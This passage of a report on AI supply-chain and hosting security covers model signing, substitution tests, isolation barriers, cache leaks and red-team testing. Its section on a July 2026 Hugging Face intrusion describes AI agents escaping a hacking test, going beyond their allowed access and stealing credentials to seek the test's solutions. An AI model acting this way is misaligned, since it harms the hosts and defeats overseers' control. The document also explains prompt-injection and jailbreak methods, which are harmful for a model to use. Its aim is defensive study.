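One signature covers the whole manifest, and publishers can sign with their existing keys and certificates, according to OpenSSF (2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a public log records the signature if the publisher signs without its own key.

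Checking a signature works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's claimed identity. The Open-OSS impostor could have validly signed its files under its own name, and the check would have failed only for users who entered OpenAI's identity. A hub could store the right identity for each known publisher and run the check for all users.

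Signatures help after someone hijacks a hub account if the thief doesn't also have the means to sign. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This would probably get far more models signed than asking authors to sign their own, but a thief who can upload files might also get them signed, depending on how the hub confirms who is uploading.

NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in NGC, its own catalogue. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release. They commonly sign the weights but not the settings files or the templates that add text around a user's message before the model reads it. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour through a template without invalidating the signature.

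Checking also lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement where models are downloaded and served "remains manual". The Sigstore project has built an add-on for Kubernetes, a program that many hosts use to run software across many machines. The add-on verifies a model's signature before it starts, but only for jobs that someone has labelled for checking. NVIDIA's signatures therefore protect a host's customers only if the host checks them.

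### Records of derivation

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes another gap, between the model a publisher signs and the copy people use. That copy is often quantized, meaning someone has rounded the model's numbers to save memory. Rounding changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, even if whoever made the copy was honest. Fine-tuning has the same effect.

A derivation record would link the two again. In the retailer's case, the laboratory would sign its original model, and the small company would sign its fine-tuned version and include the original's hash in the signed record. The managed service could check both signatures when it loads the file. If the laboratory later found a weakness, a host could search its records for every model derived from the original.

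Adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that users load on top of a base model, complicate these checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. It also notes that existing methods remeasure the entire model after even a minor update.

A signed record can still be false, since the small company could name a respected base model and use another. A hub that holds the files for both the company's model and the named base model can compare their weights, which light fine-tuning usually changes very little. Outsiders without those files have to infer which base model a model came from by how it behaves. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models often repeat the same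 answer to such questions, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times it was asked in English. Bruckner used these patterns to assign models to their documented families with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% by chance.

That is good enough to raise questions about a model's origins but not to settle them. Bruckner says Writer markets Palmyra X5 as an in-house model, but it was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical resemblance and makes no claim about intent. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's origins. NVIDIA documents one of its models as a Llama derivative, but it looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model.

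### Testing a served model from outside

A managed service can save money by running a smaller or more compressed model than the one its customers pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as covertly serving a different model from the one advertised. To test for it, a customer needs a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the developer's own service. The customer sends the same prompts to the managed service and the reference, repeating each prompt many times because answers vary, and checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model.

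Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, established the basic design. Their test asks for continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages, about ten per passage, and counts the positions at which two continuations of the same passage match. Let *a* be the average number of matches between two answers from the reference, *b* the average between two answers from the service, and *c* the average between one answer from each. The test computes

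*a* + *b* − 2*c*.

If the service runs the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To estimate how far the result can vary from zero by chance, Gao and colleagues simulated the test 1,000 times, drawing both sets of answers from the reference model.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of quantized and watermarked versions. It detected all complete model swaps except between members of the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75% in some cases.

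In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of Meta's Llama models as served by one provider. The test accepted half-precision copies as normal and still flagged 11 endpoints, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity failed every test, and several Amazon Bedrock endpoints were also flagged. Azure and Together.ai passed every test. Only Together.ai and Fireworks AI had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai. The services have changed a lot since, so these results don't indicate a provider's quality today.

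Newer tests mostly concern resellers and other intermediaries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits three unofficial services that resell access to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test, which asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The test repeats each of five questions 50 times and compares how often each option comes up. Because a reseller may recognise some of the questions and pass them to the real model, the test gives most weight to the questions that show the clearest difference. For four models, the paper estimates that an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

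| Test | What the auditor sends | Accuracy on known cases | Result on live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 requests to continue a text | Caught a median 77.4% of altered models, with 5% false alarms | 11 of 31 endpoints flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues | Diagnostic questions | Missed 5% of substitutes, with 3% false alarms | 11 of 24 endpoints failed |
| Bruckner | One-word questions in four languages | 7.3% misses and 7.3% false alarms | 10 of 34 pairs of providers diverged |
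| Miao and colleagues | 250 questions with a short list of answers | Over 99.5% correct for each of four models | Controlled tests only |

Four of the 11 live endpoints that failed in Zhang and colleagues' audit matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, for example GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little to gain from supplying a larger model, so careless routing or a mistaken match seems likelier than fraud. Other failures look more like fraud. At two resellers, requests for GPT-5 produced answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

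Passing an identity check can also be misleading. All three resellers matched the right model for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. The resellers may have served the correct model while something else about the service was badly wrong.

Bruckner's 10 diverging pairs are weaker evidence than they sound. Bruckner counted two providers of nominally the same model as diverging if they were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.227 between providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models. GPT-4 on Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service. A customer who used this test on 100 endpoints that served the advertised model would also wrongly suspect about seven of them.

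### Tampering, compression and substitution

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The host may have compressed the model to save memory, which is reasonable if it tells its customers. It may have substituted another model and charged for the original. Or someone may have tampered with the weights or added hidden instructions to cause harm. Harmless differences can also cause a failure. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings could make it fail their test. The test also cannot distinguish a substitute from the right model with an undisclosed search tool attached.

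Tampering is the most dangerous of these and may be the hardest to detect. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples, so it might flag a model with a planted backdoor. But it would also flag a harmless fine-tune, and it would not find the backdoor's trigger. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries another test on several kinds of secret change, including quantization, harmful fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak prompts and substitution of a completely different model. Miao and colleagues point out that this test requires the auditor to run the reference model, which an outsider cannot do if the developer has not released the weights.

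A dishonest service can also mix models. If it sends a fixed share *r* of requests to a substitute, each answer should appear with frequency

(1 − *r*) × its frequency in the advertised model + *r* × its frequency in the substitute.

Miao and colleagues can estimate *r* from this in simulations, and the estimate improves with more requests. The method fails if the service detects test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

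The host can answer most of these questions directly. It can compare the hash of the file it loaded with the publisher's signed manifest, and its records should show whether it compressed the model afterwards. Customers would still have to trust the host. Gao and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that would remove this need, but one such method took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

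With much less effort, a managed service could publish the exact version and numerical precision of every model it serves. Customers could then test the served model against a reference copy with the same compression, and the service would find it much harder to blame a failed test on compression.

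## Keeping customers and uploaded code apart

A host that scans every upload and checks every signature will still sometimes run hostile code, because scanners miss some malicious files and a valid signature only proves who signed. The host also needs barriers that limit what a hostile model or dataset can reach once it is running. On a hub or a managed service, customers can't build these barriers themselves and usually can't tell whether they work.

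### Why hosts should treat uploads as programs

When a managed model service loads the retailer's fine-tuned model, any code in the pickle file or the repository runs on the service's machines, which also handle other tenants' work. The "trust_remote_code" option offers no protection here because it requires consent from whoever loads the model, which on a managed service is the host.

Hubs store what people upload and also run it. Hugging Face hosts small web applications, called Spaces, that its users write. It also opens datasets automatically so that visitors can see the first few rows without downloading anything.

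Datasets can pose a security risk, though they seem safer than models because they hold text, pictures or tables. A dataset may come with a configuration file that specifies where the loading program should find the pieces and how to combine them, and some come with a loading script. Whoever writes those files has some control over the loader. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset-processing systems get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing.

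### Six barriers and what each stops

The innermost barrier is the process, a single running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a hostile model in one process can't simply read the prompts another is handling. But it can usually open any file its user account can, including files that hold passwords.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. Code inside it can't open another container's files because it can't see them. Containers use few resources and start quickly, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. Code can also escape through a flaw in the software that sets up the container, or through a careless setting that gives the container administrator's rights over the machine.

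A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel controls only that virtual machine, and must exploit a second flaw in the program that simulates the hardware to reach another virtual machine on the same host. Ordinary virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly. A micro-VM is a cut-down version that starts fast enough for a host to create one for a single job.

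Network rules limit which other machines a job can contact. They can stop a hostile model from sending stolen data to outsiders or probing the host's internal services. In particular, uploaded code should not be able to reach the metadata service commonly found on rented cloud machines, because it gives temporary credentials to programs on the machine that request them. Network rules can't prevent misuse of a connection that the job needs.

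Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs present to one another. A thief can use a stolen credential from anywhere the network allows, without breaking out of a container. The defence is to give each program a credential that expires soon and opens only what the program needs. These limits largely determine how far a break-in spreads, though they don't prevent one.

An accelerator's memory holds the model and the prompts being processed. If a host passes a chip to a new tenant without clearing this memory, the new tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data. In January 2024, Trail of Bits demonstrated this on some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm graphics chips and reconstructed a chatbot's answers from the leftover data. A host can clear the memory between tenants, divide a chip into hardware partitions, or give each tenant a whole chip. Confidential computing also prevents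 the host from reading data while it is in use.

These barriers do little to protect tenants who share one copy of a model, as tenants of managed services often do. Their requests pass through the same inference server, so a flaw in that server can expose tenants to each other.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands) got past several of these barriers at Hugging Face. The company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

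By then, OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards switched off, and the agents had escaped the test environment. According to OpenAI's August report, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and went looking for them.

One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the hub. Hugging Face's TruffleHog scan looks for this kind of leak, and the company that issues the credentials can cancel them. On 11 July an agent published a dataset in HDF5, a scientific data format that lets one file take its contents from another. When a Hugging Face worker (a program that processes datasets in the background) opened the dataset, the worker returned some of its own files, including credentials for the production systems. Another way in was a template in a dataset's configuration,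 which the loader evaluated in a way that let an agent run commands on the worker.

The 16 July disclosure described both routes as ways to run code. The security company Elastic, drawing on the later timeline, describes the HDF5 route as file disclosure, as does OpenAI's report. The difference matters to a host because production credentials leaked from a worker that never ran a hostile command. A container would not have helped, since the files were already inside it.

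Hugging Face runs its containers with Kubernetes, where each machine is a node and a group of machines managed together is a cluster. The agents eventually ran code on 41 dataset workers. From one of them, they entered a container with administrator's rights and took full control of the node it ran on. A worker's token also let them read a stored secret for the tool that manages access to the company's clusters, which they could use to list about 54 destinations.

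According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one container to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. HiddenLayer writes that the agent became administrator of multiple clusters, but OpenAI's detailed account describes administrator-equivalent access to only one cluster and says the agents started new containers in others. OpenAI elsewhere calls the administrator-equivalent access read-only.

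The agents also collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories, the staff messaging system and the virtual private network (VPN), which connects approved machines to internal systems. They added an outside machine to the VPN, which let them bypass the network rules protecting the code repositories, and downloaded four private repositories. Tailscale, which supplies the VPN, argues that safer defaults, traffic logs and identities issued to programs instead of stored keys could have reduced the risk.

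The network rules also let compromised workers fetch new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and upload their results to it. A rule against contacting unfamiliar websites would not have stopped this, because a dataset worker has to contact Hugging Face. Giving workers read-only access to Hugging Face might have stopped it.

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the attack into seven steps that security testers have known for a decade or more. One is to find the credential "scoped to everything instead of to one thing". Akamai sells security products, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* largely agrees. It says the novelty was the operator's speed and autonomy, and recommends narrow, short-lived credentials.

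Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents had been inside for about three days by then, and Akamai says the whole intrusion lasted two and a half days. If both are roughly right, Hugging Face detected the attack near its end. Much of it took place over a weekend, and one of the repairs was to make serious alerts reach an engineer within minutes "any day of the week", which presumably they had not done before.

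Hugging Face's replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Day in July 2026 | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
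| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Moving through Kubernetes and the network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

About 4,900 of the actions therefore came before the attack on the dataset workers, so the total includes actions outside Hugging Face. HiddenLayer adds that some of the record came from logs on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face might have reconstructed much less from its own logs alone.

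Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

Hugging Face closed the two routes through dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters. Mexico Business News reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, but the July disclosure does not include that figure.

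Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which lists the customer content the agents accessed as five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

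The agents' aims probably limited the damage more than the barriers did. One agent changed a private source-code repository and triggered its automated build, although nobody merged the change. Another used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. An attacker who wanted to read private models or tamper with popular ones might have done much more damage with the same access.

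Some barriers held. One agent stole a node's temporary credentials and tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets, but Kubernetes denied the requests. The outside machine the agents used as a base was a customer's container on Modal, a cloud service. They took over the container through the customer's unprotected application, but Modal says its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". OpenAI has since required a micro-VM for every job in the affected research environment. A few days before the intrusion, it had stopped giving new jobs there a shared credential that agents had used to reach one another and obtain administrator rights, but the agents soon found another way out.

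### Earlier escapes

By 2024, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz had broken into three AI hosts, each time using an ordinary customer's right to upload a model or run a job. The break-ins showed what an attacker could have reached, but nobody is known to have stolen anything through the same weaknesses. Wiz also found serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use NVIDIA's accelerators.

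| Case | Barrier that failed | Possible reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (published April 2024) | Network and credentials: a hostile model could get its node's credentials from the metadata service. Separately, a shared store of container images accepted changes from a Space | Other customers' models and applications | Hugging Face fixed the flaws with Wiz |
| Replicate (May 2024) | Network: a hostile model could tamper with an unencrypted connection to a shared queue | Other customers' prompts and answers, to read or alter | Replicate encrypted internal traffic and restricted containers' network rights |
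| SAP AI Core (July 2024) | Network: a training job could adopt an identity that the traffic filter exempted, then reach internal services that asked for no password | Customers' files and cloud credentials; control of the cluster | SAP had fixed everything by May 2024 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (September 2024) | Container: a crafted image could get access to the machine's own files | Every tenant on the machine | A new version, then another in February 2025 because the first fix was incomplete |
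| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (July 2025) | Container: a privileged set-up step accepted settings from the untrusted image | Every tenant on the machine | A new version |

All three hosts had expected customers to run their own code, but they mistakenly trusted that code once it was on the internal network, where connections lacked encryption or services lacked passwords. Both intrusions at Hugging Face began with an upload that led to a machine's credentials. In 2024 Wiz could use a node's credentials to reach other parts of the cluster, while in 2026 Kubernetes blocked a similar attempt. That looks like an improvement, though the two systems may have differed in other ways. The agents in 2026 still got through with a different token, which suggests that a host has to check every credential that uploaded code can reach, not only the one in the last report.

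The flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit could expose a host even if its network was configured perfectly. Hosts across the industry use the toolkit, which needs high privileges to connect a container to the chip. Wiz concluded that a container should never be the only barrier between tenants. Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine would have confined the damage to that tenant, though it would have used more memory and run more slowly. As with inference servers, a customer who rents a bare machine and installs the toolkit must also update it.

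### Leaks without a break-in

Tenants can also learn about each other even when every barrier works as designed. Before a model answers, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results, which many services keep for a while in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the service reuses the results for that part and starts answering sooner. When tenants share a cache, a fast response can reveal that another tenant recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

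In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues built a test for this and ran it on 17 providers in September and October 2024, using a "victim" account and an "attacker" account.

1. To measure a normal response, they sent a fresh prompt of 5,000 random letters and timed the first token of the answer.
2. To try for a cached response, the victim sent a random prompt between 1 and 25 times. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the answer.
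3. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and compared them.

Random letters rule out accidental matches, since the chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 1 in 10²⁵. For the comparison, let *F*(*t*) be the share of attempted cache hits that returned within time *t*, and *G*(*t*) the same share for normal responses. The test measures the largest gap,

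max over *t* of [*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)].

Without caching, the two sets of timings differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 1 in 100 million, and they applied a stricter limit when they tested a service several ways. They repeated the procedure with both accounts belonging to one user, then to two users in one organisation, and finally to strangers. Even with 25 victim requests per timing, one test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

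Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, this was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within an organisation, as their documentation said.

A service may have a cache even if the test doesn't detect one. DeepSeek's service reports cache hits, yet Gu and colleagues could not detect them from the timings. They used those reports to confirm that each user had a separate cache. The test also detected no caching at Together AI, a company co-founded by Liang, who worked on the study. Gu and colleagues say they tested every provider the same way.

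The leak is real but limited. The fastest responses were almost always cache hits, but many hits were too slow to distinguish from normal responses. Accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues tried to work out another user's prompt one token at a time and failed, because they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Repeating a guess doesn't help much, because the guess goes into the cache.

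An attacker who obtained the standing instructions of the retailer's chatbot could send them to the same service and perhaps learn that the chatbot had been busy recently. To recover a shopper's address, the attacker would have to guess the whole conversation up to the address and then detect a very small difference in response time. Long forms with a few private details are more exposed, because the attacker already knows most of the text.

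Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing of caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service. A separate cache for each user removes the privacy leak and probably keeps most of the savings from caching, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could instead delay cached answers until they take as long as uncached ones. This would still reduce the work done by the accelerators, but customers would no longer get faster answers.

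### How a host can test its barriers

A host can run the same kind of experiment on itself by creating two test customer accounts and planting a unique, meaningless phrase in one account's files, prompts and model. Testers then use the other account to look for the phrase by every route they can think of, including shared storage, internal services, cached prompts and leftover accelerator memory. If they find it, the host has discovered a failed barrier without putting any real customer's data at risk.

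These tests need many repetitions because tenants don't always share the same machine. Suppose a service spreads requests at random over *k* servers, each with its own cache. The chance that *n* planted requests reach the particular server that later handles the tester's request is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ.

If a service spreads requests randomly across 20 servers, a single victim request has a 5% chance of reaching the same server as the attacker's request. With 25 victim requests, the chance that at least one does is 72%. Gu and colleagues detected most shared caches after one victim request but needed 25 for the OpenAI and Azure embedding services, perhaps for this reason. A host that tested those two services with only one victim request could easily have declared them safe. The host can avoid this problem by putting both test tenants on one machine, which outsiders usually can't do.

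Testers should also start inside a container, with permission to run any code they like. The intrusions in this section all began with code or data that the host had agreed to process, so a test that only tries to break in from outside would miss most of the danger. The testers collect every credential they can find and try each one on the company's other systems. A worker that previews datasets needs only to read a dataset and save the preview. If its token also opens a secret for the cluster-access tool, as it did at Hugging Face, the host should fix that immediately. The host can then set a target, for example that no credential uploaded code can reach opens anything outside the cluster or works for more than an hour.

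Such exercises can also test the alarms. A host can leave credentials that no real program uses where an intruder would find them, so that any use is a sign of theft. It should test this on a Saturday night to see whether someone with the authority to stop the job receives the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that its agents were scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test, and OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

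Outside researchers, such as Wiz and Gu et al., find problems that a host's own staff overlook. But a responsible researcher has to stop before reading a real customer's data, and so can't prove how far a flaw reaches. Hosts can solve this by giving researchers two test tenants and written permission to cross between them. Security companies also test themselves. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* publishes scores for Mitiga's own platform against a model of the July intrusion. Mitiga sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in good scores.

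With AI agents, this testing may take much less work. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its own models to search its research environment for vulnerabilities, and a host could have agents try thousands of times to cross its security boundaries after every significant change. Repeating a test matters most just after a repair. Wiz found ways around SAP's first patch within weeks, and NVIDIA's first fix for its toolkit left part of the flaw open for more than four months.

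## Testing model behaviour across a whole catalogue

Models hosted on Azure run inside virtual machines, and Microsoft points out that they have no "magic powers" to break out. But a model can also do harm with access it is supposed to have. If the retailer's chatbot follows an instruction hidden in a driver note, it reads the order database through its normal connection, without breaking any container or network rule. To find out how easily this happens, somebody has to attack the model many times and count the successes.

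A developer can test its own model, while a managed model service can run the same attacks with the same settings on every model it sells, and repeat the tests whenever it changes a model's version, compression or filters. A hub can do the same if it pays for the computing, and its records help show which models were built from others. A company that only rents out machines normally has no right to send test requests to its customers' models.

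Outsiders can compare models too, but what they test may differ from what customers use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse its July intrusion. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that the same tests might give different results on a commercial service that hosts the model. Each service would have to run the tests on its own copy to find out.

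### Designing the test

A host with thousands of models should probably start with those that have the most customers or the most derivatives, because a weakness in those affects the most people. It then has to decide whether to test each model alone or with filters around it. CAISI tested American models with the safeguards that the public gets, and open-weight models with none added, as a customer running them alone would use them. This compares products fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves rather than the safeguards. A host that controls the filters can test both ways, which also shows how much its filters help.

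For jailbreaks, testers usually take a list of requests that a model should refuse and disguise each one in various ways. CAISI tests 30 hacking requests and scores each model on whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best against it. Prompt injection takes more work to test because testers have to place the attack in something the model reads while doing a legitimate job. CAISI gives the model a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, hides an attack in one of them, and checks whether the model carries out the attacker's task. It first tries 31 public attacks on practice scenarios and uses only the most successful in the real test. An average over all 31 would make the model look safer than it is, since a real attacker would soon drop the ones that fail.

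Public attacks also become less effective as models are updated. In an earlier study, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, but new attacks designed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the known ones. A host therefore needs some attacks that adapt to each model, and new ones for each round of testing. *Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes the July run of a recurring test by the security company F5. That run covered 55 models and featured a jailbreak that hides harmful requests in cyberpunk stories.

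Grading is easiest for prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the model followed the injected instruction, such as by sending an email or changing a file. Jailbreak tests require reading the answers, and at this scale another language model usually does it. Compliance alone can be a poor measure, because a model may agree to a request and then write something useless. CAISI also counted the relevant details in each answer, and found that the best jailbreak for hacking requests tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

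Publishing a full list of working attacks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass that particular test. A host could instead publish its method, the success rates and the exact version of each model, and send the attacks only to the developers of the affected models.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what the tester counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition whose participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these submissions, 8,648 succeeded. The paper's success rate of 3.2% is based on all attempts. If only submissions were counted, the rate would be 12.8%.

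*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. A rate for single attempts and a rate for the best of 50 attempts are different quantities, even if both are reported as the attack success rate.

Even a well-defined rate is only an estimate. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

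1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If a tester sees no successes in *n* tries, the highest true success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Independent tries | Chance of seeing a 1% attack at least once | Highest plausible rate if no try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
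| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A host that tests many models is especially likely to rank some of them too highly because of luck. Suppose it makes 100 attack attempts on each of 1,000 models, and every attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding. About 48 models will get a perfect score by luck and share first place. The host can largely avoid this by testing the top models again with new attacks before publishing a ranking.

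The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which they often aren't. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, US AISI (now CAISI) raised its average attack success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating its attacks several times. Two independent tries, each with a 57% chance of success, would have given 82%. Some of the attacks probably failed nearly every time, so repeating them added little. A thousand tries of the same ten attacks therefore reveal much less than a thousand different attacks.

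Grader errors matter most for the safest models. If the grader recognises a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the measured rate is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With *s* at 90% and *f* at 2%, a model with a true failure rate of zero would still score 2%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would score 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the second model's recorded failures would be grading errors. A host can estimate *s* and *f* by having people check a sample of the grades, then correct the score. It has to do this for each model because some models' answers may be harder to grade.

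Microsoft compared its automated grader with human graders on 500 short English texts and some image tasks. They agreed less often about violence and hate than about sexual content and self-harm, partly because they followed different guidelines. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of open-weight models, warns that its automated judge may have produced both false positives and false negatives. Chouldechova and colleagues examine what happens when testers generate many answers and keep only the most harmful. If the same grader picks and marks the answer, the search favours answers that the grader wrongly considers harmful.

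### Recent comparisons

In the three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by attacking 13 models, whose names were hidden, in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark an important deadline reminder as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

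All 13 models failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at 8.5%. These figures count an attack as successful only if the model's final answer also hides it, which lowers them considerably. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer hid the attack in only about half of those. The higher figure may be more relevant to a retailer worried about leaks of customer data, since a leak does harm whether or not the chatbot hides it.

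These rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt in ordinary use, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to guess. On the other hand, the competition allowed only one turn, so participants couldn't adapt to the model's reply.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half the rate for Gemini. Customers can't substitute a model's general ability for a security test.

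Several groups have since tested newer models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and reported what it cost to get past their safeguards against high-risk misuse. Cost is a useful alternative to a success rate because it includes the attacker's effort. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) at Cisco tested leading closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations.

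| Comparison | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 from 2025 | Human attacks on agents, mostly with concealment | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and others | Best of 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded against GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and others | Automated attacks adapted to each model | GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
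| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | 4 from 2026 | Cost of getting past safeguards | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held; Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 |
| Conley and Chang | Closed frontier models | Single prompts and longer conversations | The two tests ranked the models differently |

A host that used only the 31 public attacks might have called GLM-5.2 immune to hijacking. CAISI's adaptive test showed that the model could be hijacked, though it covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack. Conley and Chang found that which model is safest depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, which makes a single ranking difficult.

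Such differences can be very large. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. A fairly small test is enough to detect a difference of that size.

### Attacks that work on many models

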